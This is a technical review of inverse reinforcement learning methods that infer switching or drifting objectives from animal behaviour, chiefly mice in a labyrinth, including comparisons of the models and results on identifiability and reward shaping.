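In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues gave each of 20 mice free access from its home cage to a dark maze for seven hours. The maze branches like a tree from a single entrance, through six levels of junctions, to 64 dead ends. Later studies use the 63 junctions and 64 dead ends as 127 states. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day, and their only source was a port at one of the dead ends, which gave one drop at most every 90 seconds. The other ten had water in their cages and got none in the maze.

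All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Late in the night, about 75% of their trips from the entrance to the port took the shortest route, which is six steps. They also kept exploring. After a drink they usually left the port during the 90-second pause, although nothing forced them to. Water, home and exploration are therefore plausible objectives, but nobody knows which one a mouse was pursuing at any given step.

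A mouse in the maze was about equally likely to leave at any point in a visit. A memoryless switch to "go home" would produce this pattern, whereas a steadily growing wish to go home would make leaving more likely as the visit went on. By contrast, mice were most likely to re-enter the maze just after returning to the cage, and the rate fell by a factor of four over the next minute. A plain Markov chain with a single "stay in the cage" mode can't reproduce that decline.

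Behaviour can also change because an animal learns. At least five of the ten thirsty mice improved abruptly. One of them, after about 35 minutes in the maze, began making long, direct trips to the port five times as often. The others improved more gradually. A model with a fixed policy for each mode could wrongly label these improvements as switches, even though the mouse's knowledge changed rather than its objective.

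### Rewards that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that an animal always pursues a blend of objectives and that the blend changes gradually. The reward for being in state s at time t is

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each uₖ is a goal map, which assigns a reward to every state. One map might reward only the water port, for example, and another only the way home. The weight αₖ,ₜ determines how much map k counts at time t, and it follows a Gaussian random walk:

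αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²

A small σ makes the weights change slowly. At every time step, the soft Bellman equation turns the current blend into a policy as if that blend would last forever, so this agent also does not anticipate changes. With 127 states and 20 time steps, a separate reward for every state and time would require 2,540 unknowns, but two goal maps and their weights need only 294.

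The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed. In the second step, the random walk penalises large changes in the weights from one time step to the next. Ashwood and colleagues tested the procedure on 200 simulated trajectories of 50 steps each, generated with drifting weights, and recovered both the maps and the weights accurately.

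For the real mice, they first used a clustering algorithm to select trips with similar routes and timing. This left 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the others, each only about 20 time points long at one-second intervals. The model needed two maps for the thirsty mice, a water map with a high reward at the port and a home map with a high reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, while the weight on the home map rose. For the other mice, the second map was an "explore" map with rewards at many places in the maze but not at home. In both groups, the model predicted held-out trips far better than two methods that assume a fixed reward function.

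Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling weight on water to satiation and fatigue. The timing makes this doubtful, because home became more rewarding than water after only about six seconds, when a mouse had had little time to tire and could have drunk at most one drop. A simpler explanation is that a practised mouse reaches the port in a few seconds and turns back, in which case its objective would change abruptly at a particular place.

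The model would show such a change as a smooth curve if the mice turned back at slightly different times, because all the trajectories share the same weights. Suppose many walkers on the ring start in mode C, which favours clockwise steps, and each jumps permanently to mode A with probability 0.1 per step. After seven steps, 48% of the walkers are still in mode C and about 49% of all moves are clockwise, so a shared curve would show almost no preference for either direction, although every walker has a strong one. Over the whole recording, the inferred preference would fade smoothly from clockwise to anticlockwise.

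Selecting similar trips reduces this blurring, but if the selected trips all end at about the same time, the wish to go home will appear to grow during a trip, even if mice in general are no more likely to leave late in a visit than early.

### The case for jumps

Zhu and colleagues argue for jumps partly from earlier experiments, by a team that included Ashwood and Pillow, in which mice making perceptual decisions alternated between a few discrete strategies. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* similarly reports that mice switched between several performance states as they classified sounds or visual patterns by licking one of two ports. These experiments show that behaviour can change abruptly, but performance can change without a change in objective. The second experiment deliberately covered arousal levels from drowsy to highly alert, and a mouse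 may want the same reward when drowsy as when alert.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model directly on their five-by-five grid, where a simulated agent may change its objective at a barrier or give up at the eighth step. Given enough trajectories, their Markov-chain model predicted held-out behaviour almost as well as the true policies did. The drift model improved only slightly with a second goal map. Early in the episode it overestimated the chance that the agent had given up, and after the eighth step it underestimated that chance.

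Raising σ should make abrupt changes easier to fit, but varying it from 0.01 to 10 made little difference. This may be because all trajectories share the same weights. A larger σ lets those weights change more sharply, but they still change at the same times in every trajectory, and these agents ran into barriers at different times. The test also favours jumps, since the simulated agent's objective did jump.

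On the 200 labyrinth trips by thirsty mice, the Markov-chain model again had the higher held-out log-likelihood. The Bayesian information criterion favoured two modes, which Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty" and "tired". In the thirsty mode, the mouse heads straight for the port, and in the tired mode it returns to the entrance and stays there. Averaged over all trips, the probability of the thirsty mode falls gradually, much like the water weight in the drift model, so a gradual average is compatible with either jumps or drift.

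For the mice that had water at home, the two modes were "exploring" and "tired". In this fit, an exploring mouse is more likely to switch to the tired mode at the next step than to keep exploring. Under a plain Markov chain, exploring segments would therefore last less than two steps on average, which is very short for an objective.

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose repeatedly between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water, and the experimenters swapped the spouts once a mouse was choosing correctly at least 75% of the time. Each state recorded the last three choices and their outcomes, because longer memories led to overfitting. The three modes differed mainly in what a mouse did after a trial:

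| Mode | After getting water | After getting none | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Usually stays | Usually switches | 86% |
| Disengaged | Usually stays | Chooses about at random | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switches | Usually switches | 56% |

The exploration mode appeared mostly just after a swap, especially if the mouse had been in the exploitation mode before it. This suggests that an attentive mouse notices the change and tests both spouts. But the mouse may want water throughout. Its information about the water's location changes after a swap, and three trials of memory may not fully capture that information. A hidden mode can make up for the missing memory, so these results are better evidence for discrete strategies than for discrete desires. The experiment also did not include a drift model for comparison.

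### How much of the lead comes from jumps

In the grid test, Zhu and colleagues' method beat the drift model even when both had only one reward function. Jumps can't explain that lead, because a method with one reward function can't jump to another. They attribute the lead to their solver, which computes the rewards in closed form, whereas the drift model estimates them by gradient ascent.

The form of the rewards may matter at least as much. The drift model gives each state one reward, so each map of the labyrinth has 127 numbers. The closed-form solver rewards state-action pairs, so it can also fit habits, such as a tendency to turn left, that no reward on places alone would produce. Zhu and colleagues also gave their own method an advantage by choosing its runs by test score, while they ran the drift model with its published settings.

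A later test by Sheng and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the solver from the effect of switching. It uses the grid agent with the hidden frustration counter. Maximum causal entropy, a standard method for a single reward function, is the one that Ashwood and colleagues extended to build the drift model. The errors below measure how far the state values under the inferred rewards are from the true ones:

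| Method | Reward functions | Error while pursuing the goal | Error after giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Closed-form solver | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Closed-form solver with a Markov chain | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |

While the agent is pursuing the goal, replacing maximum causal entropy with the closed-form solver cuts the error by more than half, and adding a second reward function then increases it slightly. After the agent gives up, the solver makes almost no difference, but a second reward function reduces the error. A single reward function probably fits the goal well because most of the recorded steps serve it, so switching helps with the rarer objective instead.

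Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error under both objectives, but their table shows that the single reward function had a lower error for the goal. PRISM's result also varied more across the five folds, with a reported spread of 0.37, compared with 0.02 for the single reward function.

Recovering rewards and predicting actions can also favour different models. In Zhu and colleagues' own grid test, the drift model with σ = 0.1 had an error of 2.97 for the goal, compared with 5.58 for the model with jumps, although it predicted behaviour less well and did poorly on the objective of giving up. (These errors use a different formula from those in the table.)

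Each model's gain from a second objective is a better guide than its raw score, because the solver and the form of the rewards stay the same within each model. This measure still favours jumps, since the Markov-chain model gained much more than the drift model on both the grid and the thirsty mice. But the Markov chain can place a switch at a different time in each trajectory, while the drift model has to use one curve for all of them. A fairer comparison would give each trajectory its own drifting weights and use the same kind of rewards as the Markov chain. Without that comparison, the results show only that a shared curve describes these mice poorly, not that their objectives jump.

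### Longer recordings of the same mice

Ke and colleagues cut the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 node visits each (119,000 steps in total), without selecting for similar trips. Rosenberg and colleagues report about 2,000 decisions an hour, so each trajectory covers roughly a quarter of an hour. The drift model would not work here in its original form, because it assumes that all trajectories share one curve, and these trajectories begin at arbitrary points in the night.

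Their method, SWIRL, found three modes without being given the location of the port or the entrance. The mode Ke and colleagues call "water" rewards the port, "home" rewards the first junction inside the entrance, and "explore" rewards most of the rest of the maze. With a fourth mode, the explore mode split into two similar ones, and the held-out score levelled off after that.

History improved the fit both in the switching probability and in the reward. The best of the four main versions let the switching probability depend on the mouse's location and the reward depend on its last two locations. In the explore mode, a mouse at the port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense given the 90-second wait for the next drop. Extending the memory to three or four locations raised the held-out score further but hardly changed the segments.

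In the full version, visits to the port consistently fall near the end of a water segment. Ke and colleagues did not tell the algorithm where the port was, so this pattern is good evidence that the water mode corresponds to something real. Simpler versions switch rapidly and produce water segments that never reach the port.

The home mode is less certain. The first junction is also the only connection between the two halves of the maze, so a mouse passes through it both when leaving the maze and when crossing to the other half. Some "home" segments may therefore be crossings. The segments also don't show that the changes were abrupt, because SWIRL divides any recording into segments, even if the objective drifts.

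### A higher score on the labyrinth

Sheng and colleagues fitted PRISM to the same 238 trajectories and found similar water, home and explore modes. They report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with a memory of two locations. Taken at face value, the difference of 0.08 means PRISM gives a typical recorded move a probability about 8% higher.

However, PRISM's network reads the very move that the model is supposed to predict, which can inflate the score. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the policy probabilities averaged with the network's weights:

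g(a) = Σₖ fₖ(s, a) π(a | s, k)

Here fₖ(s, a) is the weight on mode k after the network has read the earlier steps, state s and action a. If the values of g for all possible moves add up to Z instead of 1, the probability of the recorded move is g(a) / Z, and the correct score is lower than the reported one by the average of ln Z. An average ln Z of 0.08 would cancel PRISM's lead, for example if Z were 1.083 at every step.

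A small change in the weights is enough to reach that value. Suppose a junction has three exits and the mouse has three modes, and in each mode it takes a different preferred exit with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. If the modes are equally likely, every exit has a probability of one third. If the network receives the move as input and raises the weight on the mode that prefers it from 33% to 40%, with the rest split evenly, the recorded move scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, whichever exit the mouse took. The three scores add up to 1.08, which accounts for almost the entire lead even though the network has predicted nothing.

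The inflation may be smaller, because the penalties on rapid changes in the weights limit how closely the network can follow each move. But the lead is small too, so the published scores don't show which method predicts mice better. The correction would take little computation, because a mouse has at most three possible moves at any node. One could give the network each of them in turn and divide by the total.

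The problem doesn't affect the score with one reward function, −0.87, because there are no weights to adjust. SWIRL's score of −0.73 is better by 0.14 per step. Some of this improvement comes from SWIRL's memory of the previous location, which helps to predict the movements of a mouse that keeps walking in the same direction, even if its objective never changes.

The result also depends on the network. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the three-mode score fell to −0.87, the same as with a single reward function.

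### Mice without a task

Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena, with no water to find or route to learn. An earlier analysis had divided the video into short units of behaviour, such as walking, grooming and sniffing. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common types and merged consecutive repeats, which gave 159 trajectories of 300 units each. The state is the current type of behaviour, and the action is the next type.

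The best fit had five modes and switching probabilities that depended on the current behaviour. In this dataset, making the rewards also depend on the previous behaviour lowered the held-out score. Ke and colleagues suggest this happened because merging the repeats lets some steps last much longer than others. They also conclude that the behaviour lacks this kind of longer-term dependence.

Overfitting is another possible explanation. With one more behaviour in the history, each mode has up to 729 rewards instead of 81, and the extra rewards can make predictions worse even if history matters a little. The result therefore shows that the longer history didn't improve predictions in this dataset, but mice may still take into account what they have just done.

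Two of the modes that became more common later in the recordings strongly reward pausing, which matches the earlier observation that the mice gradually slow down. But the gradual trend appears across many animals, and without a competing drift model we can't tell whether each mouse slowed down in steps or continuously.

The recordings include dopamine levels in a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum. Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in reward, so these levels offer a rare check on inferred rewards that doesn't rely on behaviour. The correlations between the five reward maps and average dopamine levels were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. The two highest are encouraging, but they correspond to only 16% and 23% of the variance, and the second map has almost no relation to dopamine. If dopamine measured the reward that drives behaviour in every mode, all five maps should have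 matched it.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for such a link without switching. It uses the same dataset but infers a probability distribution for each reward instead of a single number. It compares the mean reward with dopamine and attributes the match to its use of skewed distributions, since dopamine signals in rodents are also skewed. A correlation with dopamine therefore gives some support to the inferred rewards, but it is not specific evidence for modes.

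### Movements that blend

In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue against abrupt switches. Three of the four authors had also worked on SWIRL. The paper describes behaviour as a mixture of reusable components, or motifs, whose weights follow a Gaussian random walk, as in the drift model. Several motifs can be active at once, so the model can represent a mouse walking and sniffing at the same time.

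Wang and colleagues tested the method on the positions of eight points on a mouse's body, recorded 30 times a second. The method's weights predicted human labels of the behaviour better than the output of three other methods, including a widely used one based on a hidden Markov model. It was also better at distinguishing real pairs of posture and movement from mismatched ones. They conclude that continuous combinations describe natural behaviour better than abrupt switches.

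The evidence on movement supports them, but it is less informative about objectives because they did not infer any rewards from the body recordings. A mouse can turn smoothly from walking to grooming within a second and still decide abruptly to go home. In the labyrinth, Wang and colleagues first divided the recordings into water, home and exploration modes, then found that most motifs belonged mainly to one mode. This result is compatible with discrete objectives but doesn't test them, because the researchers had made the division beforehand.

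Wang and colleagues' reward map for exploration also differs from SWIRL's. They find a lower reward near the water port and suggest that exploring mice temporarily lose interest in water, whereas Ke and colleagues find a substantial reward for reaching the port in the same mode. Both analyses use the same labyrinth experiment and the same three objectives, so agreeing on the modes does not guarantee that two analyses will agree on what the mice find rewarding.

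## What could unlimited data reveal about the rewards and the switches?

Even unlimited data can't distinguish two models of an agent that assign the same probability to every trajectory. A quantity is identifiable if those probabilities determine it uniquely. For a switching agent, the data must determine each mode's policy and the switching law, and the policies must then determine the reward functions. Unlimited data often reveals the policies, although the exceptions include some realistic cases. It doesn't reveal the rewards unless the observer adds assumptions or data from other circumstances.

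The names of the modes are never identifiable. Swapping the names C and A on the ring changes no probability, and three modes can be named in six ways. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, regard identifiability up to such relabelling as good enough for maximum likelihood. But the names need care when someone compares two fits, since mode 1 in one mouse may correspond to mode 3 in another.

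### What the order of the moves reveals

Suppose the walker on the ring chooses its mode independently at every step, with equal chances. Each move is then clockwise with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, regardless of earlier moves, so the recording is equivalent to a series of fair coin tosses. Two modes that go clockwise with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 would produce the same distribution of moves, as would a single mode that goes either way half the time, so an observer could not distinguish these three cases even with unlimited data.

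The original walker keeps its mode with probability 0.9, and this persistence leaves a trace. Count a clockwise move as 1 and an anticlockwise move as 0. The average is 0.5 overall, 0.3 higher in mode C and 0.3 lower in mode A. Two moves are related only through their modes, and the correlation between modes k steps apart is (2 × 0.9 − 1)ᵏ, or 0.8ᵏ. The covariances between moves are therefore

one step apart: 0.3² × 0.8 = 0.072

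two steps apart: 0.3² × 0.8² = 0.0576

An observer can recover the mode's persistence probability and the two policies from these numbers. Their ratio is 0.8, so the mode persists with probability (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. Dividing 0.072 by 0.8 gives 0.09, whose square root is 0.3, so the two policies go clockwise with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Using the negative root, −0.3, only swaps the names of the modes.

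Neighbouring pairs of moves would not be enough. Policies of 0.9 and 0.1 with a persistence of 0.725 also give a covariance of 0.072 at one step, and only the covariance at two steps, which would be 0.0324, rules them out. The calculation also assumes that the modes are equally common. Without that assumption, the two policies and the two probabilities of leaving a mode are all unknown. Three consecutive moves still suffice to find these four values because, besides the two covariances, they supply the overall share of clockwise moves and the average product of the three moves' deviations from that share.

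### Conditions from hidden Markov theory

This calculation is a special case of a theorem in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013). The theorem states that the probabilities of three consecutive observations identify a stationary hidden Markov model, up to relabelling, if the number of modes is known and two conditions hold. The modes' output distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. The matrix of switching probabilities must have full rank, meaning that its rows are also linearly independent. The second condition fails when the walker draws its mode afresh, because both rows are (0.5, 0.5).

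The proof relies on the three observations being independent of one another once the middle mode is known. Their joint probabilities therefore form a three-way table that is a sum of K simple products. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal guarantees that this sum is unique under these conditions, whereas a two-way table can be written as many different sums of products.

The rank condition can also fail in a model whose modes do persist. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) constructs models that lack full rank and cannot be identified even though their output distributions are linearly independent. For example, a mouse's "explore" mode could consist of two modes, one favouring left turns and the other right turns, with one chosen at random at every exploring step. The recording then reveals only their blend, so any other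 pair with the same blend fits equally well.

Linear independence also restricts how many modes the theorem covers. With two actions, as on the ring, at most two policies can be linearly independent, so three modes are too many. Allman and colleagues cover such cases with longer stretches of data. For K modes and m possible outputs, they prove that 2k + 1 consecutive observations are enough if

(k + m − 1)! / (k! (m − 1)!) ≥ K

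Three modes with two actions require k = 2, or five consecutive moves. Four modes with 32 actions require only three.

Their result is "generic", meaning that the parameter values for which it fails have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never hit them. But researchers don't draw models at random. The 14 modes of the agent with the frustration counter have only two distinct policies, so Gassiat's condition fails, and a model whose modes duplicate each other exactly could be one of the exceptions that Allman and colleagues leave aside.

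### When the policy depends on the state

These theorems cover ordinary hidden Markov models, but an agent's action also depends on its state, which depends on its previous action. Allman and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they knew of no identifiability results for hidden modes that govern a Markov chain in this way.

Later results cover continuous data. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, consider a series in which each value has a Gaussian distribution that depends on the previous value and the mode. They treat the series as a mixture with one component for every possible mode sequence. If the Gaussian means and covariances are analytic functions of the previous value, the components are linearly independent, and the data identify each mode's behaviour up to relabelling. If the modes follow a plain Markov chain, the data also identify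 its switching probabilities. Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane (2026), in *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families*, extend the approach to other continuous distributions, such as the Gamma and Laplace, but still require switches not to depend on past observations.

In *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) let the switching law depend on the continuous state. Their proof compares histories that end in the same continuous state but make different modes likely. To guarantee that such histories exist, they assume that in some region every mode is more likely to continue than to end, and that the modes behave differently enough there.

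None of these theorems covers the models fitted to the behaviour of mice and taxi drivers, which have finitely many states and actions and sometimes a switching law that varies with the state. The analytic condition ensures that two different functions agree only on a negligible set of points, but it has no counterpart in finite models, where two different policies in a maze can agree in half the rooms. The claims below about finite models are therefore inferences, not proven results.

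On a ring with an even number of numbered cells, two models can give every trajectory the same probability even though one has a stable objective and the other changes its objective at most steps. Suppose the observer allows each mode to have a different policy in each cell. The true model has a persistent mode C that prefers clockwise moves everywhere. In the alternative model, the first mode prefers clockwise moves in even cells and anticlockwise moves in odd cells, the second mode has the opposite preferences, and the mode changes with probability 0.9 at every step. The walker alternates between even and odd cells, so a change of mode in the alternative model usually preserves the preferred direction. In both models, the switching matrix has full rank and the two policies are linearly independent in every cell.

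With a plain chain, this trick works only if the two modes have the same probability of ending. With a state-dependent law, it works for any two modes, because the switching probabilities can differ between even and odd cells. The mouse labyrinth has the same structure if every recorded step takes the mouse one level up or down. Assuming that modes tend to persist rules out the rapidly switching version. Zhu and colleagues started their search from persistent modes, which makes the search less likely to reach that version. But requiring persistence in every state would also rule out a mouse that always changes its objective after a drink.

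Another problem with state-dependent switching is that an observer can learn that the objective changes in a corridor, but not where. Suppose an agent passes through two cells in which it has only one possible action, and each mode flips with probability 0.1 on leaving each cell. The chance of a net change is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A law with no flips on leaving the first cell and a flip probability of 0.18 on leaving the second gives the same data, because nothing the agent does between the cells reveals its mode.

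Unlimited data can also reveal each mode's policy, at least when the dynamics are known and partly random. Suppose that any action could have led to each state the agent reached. Dividing the frequency of each triple of actions in three consecutive states by the probabilities of the two transitions gives a three-way table like the one in Gassiat's proof. This table determines the policies, up to the names of the modes, if every mode occurs in these states, the policies in each state are linearly independent, and the switching matrices have full rank. The names can be matched between two states if the agent can reach both from a third, since the same switching matrix then governs both transitions. On the even ring, no cell leads to both an even and an odd cell, which is why the names can be swapped in the odd cells alone.

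### From a policy to its rewards

Now suppose that the observer knows every mode's policy exactly. For an agent that does not anticipate switches, each mode is an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what a softmax policy says about the rewards behind it. Replacing Q in the softmax rule by its definition and rearranging gives

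r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v is the agent's value function. The recording reveals π and P, but not v. Any function v will do, because if we put the resulting rewards into the soft Bellman equation, then

ln Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)) = ln Σₐ π(a | s) exp(v(s)) = v(s)

The last step holds because the action probabilities add up to 1. Since the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, v is the value function for these rewards, and the policy is π.

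Two reward functions therefore produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by

Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

for some function Φ of the state, called a potential. This is potential shaping. Kang traces the result back to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and m actions there are nm rewards, but the policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, or 127 in the labyrinth.

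Shaping can greatly change a reward map while leaving the predicted behaviour exactly the same. Suppose a mouse gets 5 for stepping into the water port and nothing for leaving it, with a discount factor of 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the port and 0 elsewhere. After shaping, the reward for stepping in is 5 − 9 = −4, the reward for leaving is 10, and staying for another step earns 1 more than before. The new map seems to describe a mouse that dislikes arriving at the port and likes leaving it.

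Each mode has a separate policy and therefore its own potential, so three modes in the labyrinth leave 381 free numbers. The fitted reward for reaching the port can be higher in the "water" mode than in the "explore" mode simply because the fitting method picked different potentials for the two modes. Different potentials could also explain part of the disagreement between Wang's and Ke's maps of the explore mode, but nobody has tested this.

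Some rewards can still be compared between modes if each action leads to a known next state. When two routes have the same start, end and number of steps, shaping adds the same amount to each route's total discounted reward, namely Φ at the start minus the discounted Φ at the end. The difference in total discounted reward between the routes is therefore identifiable within each mode. An observer can tell whether a thirsty mouse prefers one route over the other more strongly than an exploring mouse does, but not which mouse gets more reward at the port.

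Even that comparison assumes the agent is equally random in every mode. Cao and colleagues assume a known noise level λ, which multiplies ln π(a | s) in the formula for the rewards. A tired animal that chooses more randomly is indistinguishable from one with smaller rewards. The discount factor γ also has to be assumed, because the formula gives a set of rewards for every γ below 1.

### How the ambiguity changes if the agent expects to switch

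An aware agent plans over pairs of state and mode. Applying the result of Cao and colleagues to these pairs gives

r(s, a; z) = ln π(a | s, z) + v(s, z) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_z′ P(z′ | z, s) v(s′, z′)

Each pair still has one free number, but the modes are no longer separate, because changing the potential in one mode changes the rewards in every mode that can lead to it. The closest published formula is in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025), with the time step in place of the mode. The agent in that paper knows in advance which reward function will apply at each step, so the formula has no average over next modes.

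Suppose a mouse in the water mode gets a reward of 3 for being at the port and always switches to the home mode as it leaves. If we raise v(s, home) by 5 in every state and adjust the home-mode rewards to match, then with γ = 0.9 the water-mode reward for being at the port falls by 4.5, to −1.5. The policy stays the same in both modes, so an observer who knows that the mouse expects the switch can't tell whether it goes to the port for the water or because it values switching to the home mode afterwards.

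### What narrows the set of rewards

The ambiguity arises because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Observing the agent in a second environment, with the same rewards but different dynamics or a different discount factor, can separate the two. Each environment gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function. Cao and colleagues set the two formulas equal, which gives one linear equation in the two value functions for every state and action. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the value functions, and therefore the reward function, up to a constant.

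*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when the method fails. The data cannot rule out a new reward function if shaping produces it in both environments, using one potential in the first and another in the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two environments and for three.

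If the ring has an even number of cells, the walker alternates between even and odd cells whatever it does. A bonus for being in an even cell then affects no decision under any discount factor, so observing walkers with different discount factors can't reveal it. If the ring has an odd number of cells, two discount factors are enough.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments and assume that the agent acts optimally and its rewards depend only on the state. If the experimenter can impose any dynamics, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the rewards up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. If the agent instead followed a softmax policy with a known noise level, the experimenter could also recover the scale from how consistently the agent chooses.

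Observing a switching agent in several modes in one maze cannot replace observing it in several environments, because each mode adds a new reward function to estimate. The experimenter would have to change the maze, for example by closing a passage, then observe the same modes again and match them between the two recordings. A wrong match would often be detectable, especially with more than two actions, because no single reward function would satisfy all the equations. The method also assumes that closing the passage doesn't change what the animal wants.

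If rewards depend only on the state, the differences between action probabilities have to come entirely from where the actions lead:

ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s) = γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] v(s′)

Data can contradict this restriction. In mode C on the ring with γ = 0.9, it would require 0.9 × [v(next cell clockwise) − v(next cell anticlockwise)] = ln 4 in every cell. The left sides sum to zero around the ring, but the right sides are all positive, so no reward for being in particular cells could make the walker prefer clockwise moves everywhere.

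Cao and colleagues prove that, when a solution exists and every action leads to a known next state, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links joins them. The states are not all linked in the even ring, or in the labyrinth if the mouse moves one level at every step. The same linking made the names of the modes consistent between states.

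If an agent that does not anticipate switches passes the test, one unknown constant remains in each mode, so we can identify differences in reward between places within a mode but still can't compare reward levels between modes. The restriction rules out less for an aware agent. The trick with the port and the home mode changes only rewards for being in a particular state and mode, so the restriction still allows it, and even the port's reward relative to other places in the water mode remains undetermined.

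Economists usually take a different route and assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. Kang gives the example of a bus operator that decides when to replace engines, where the price of a new engine is known. If the known action a₀ has a reward of zero, the formula becomes an equation for v alone:

v(s) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′) − ln π(a₀ | s)

It has exactly one solution, which then determines all the other rewards. But the assumption does not come from the data, and it cannot be disproved by observing behaviour because it is compatible with any policy. For a switching agent, it has to hold in every mode. Setting the reward for resting to zero in every mode would make reward levels comparable across modes, but it assumes that rest is worth the same to a thirsty mouse as to a tired one.

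Zhu and Sheng use a solver that builds in a similar choice without outside information. Because its rewards sum to zero in each state, the water port gets the same average reward as a corridor in every mode. Their maps can show which actions a mode favours, but this convention determines how the rewards compare between places.

Cao and colleagues show that a known deadline can also make it possible to identify the rewards up to a constant, because the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches. The reward function must stay the same until then, the final reward must be known, and the routes must be sufficiently varied. The agent must also plan for the deadline, so the end of a recording is not enough.

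Shehab and colleagues instead look for the sequence of reward functions with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each segment as far as one constant reward function can explain it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches. But the algorithm requires the policy at every time step, which an observer can estimate only from many trajectories that switch at the same times. The resulting rewards may not be unique, and the true objective may have changed more often than the minimum.

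Known features can remove the ambiguity with fewer observations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a change in the weights leaves behaviour the same only if it amounts to potential shaping. With only a few features, there may be no such change except adding a constant to the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses this case for a single reward function with a finite horizon. The curvature of its fitting objective shows which combinations of weights the behaviour determines. However, if the features leave out something the agent cares about, the fitted weights may be precise but misleading.

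### States that a mode never visits

A policy can be observed directly only in states the agent visits, and Amin and Singh treat a trajectory as revealing a partial policy defined on those states. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, so an unlimited recording eventually covers every state the agent remains able to reach.

For a switching agent, though, the observer needs to see the agent visit the state in each mode. If an agent always gives up and heads home when it meets a barrier, the observer may see it beyond the barrier only in the homeward mode. The observer then learns nothing about the outward policy there, even from thousands of visits. This can also limit what the observer can infer about states the agent does visit in the outward mode, because the economists' equation for v at one state uses its value at the next. The observer could use features that the two areas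 share to infer the missing policy, provided the agent responds to them in the same way on both sides of the barrier.

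## How much data does it take to locate a switch?

The amount of data needed to locate a switch depends mainly on whether all the trajectories switch at the same step. If they do, as drivers might when a toll comes into effect at a fixed hour, every extra trajectory adds evidence about that step. If each trajectory switches at its own time, extra trajectories improve the estimates of the policies and the switching law, but only the moves near a particular switch help to locate it.

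### Trajectories that switch together

Shehab and colleagues study the shared case over a fixed number of steps, with an agent that knows its future reward functions. The observer estimates a separate policy πₜ(a | s) for each step t from the share of trajectories in state s at that step that took action a.

A change in this policy doesn't prove that the objective switched. An agent with a deadline acts differently as the deadline approaches, even if its reward function stays the same. The observer therefore has to ask whether a single reward function could have produced a whole series of policies. The formula for the rewards behind a softmax policy now has a time index:

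rₜ(s, a) = ln πₜ(a | s) + vₜ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′)

Here v is zero after the last step. If the reward may differ at every step, v can take any value at the earlier steps, and the data can't rule out a new objective at each step. Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the fewest switches.

Requiring the rewards to stay the same throughout an interval makes the equation testable. With 25 states and five actions, an interval of ten steps gives 1,250 equations but only 375 unknowns (125 rewards and 250 values). Policies that come from one constant reward function satisfy all the equations, but arbitrary policies almost never do.

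The algorithm works backwards:

1. Start at the last step and find the longest interval ending there that one constant reward function can explain.
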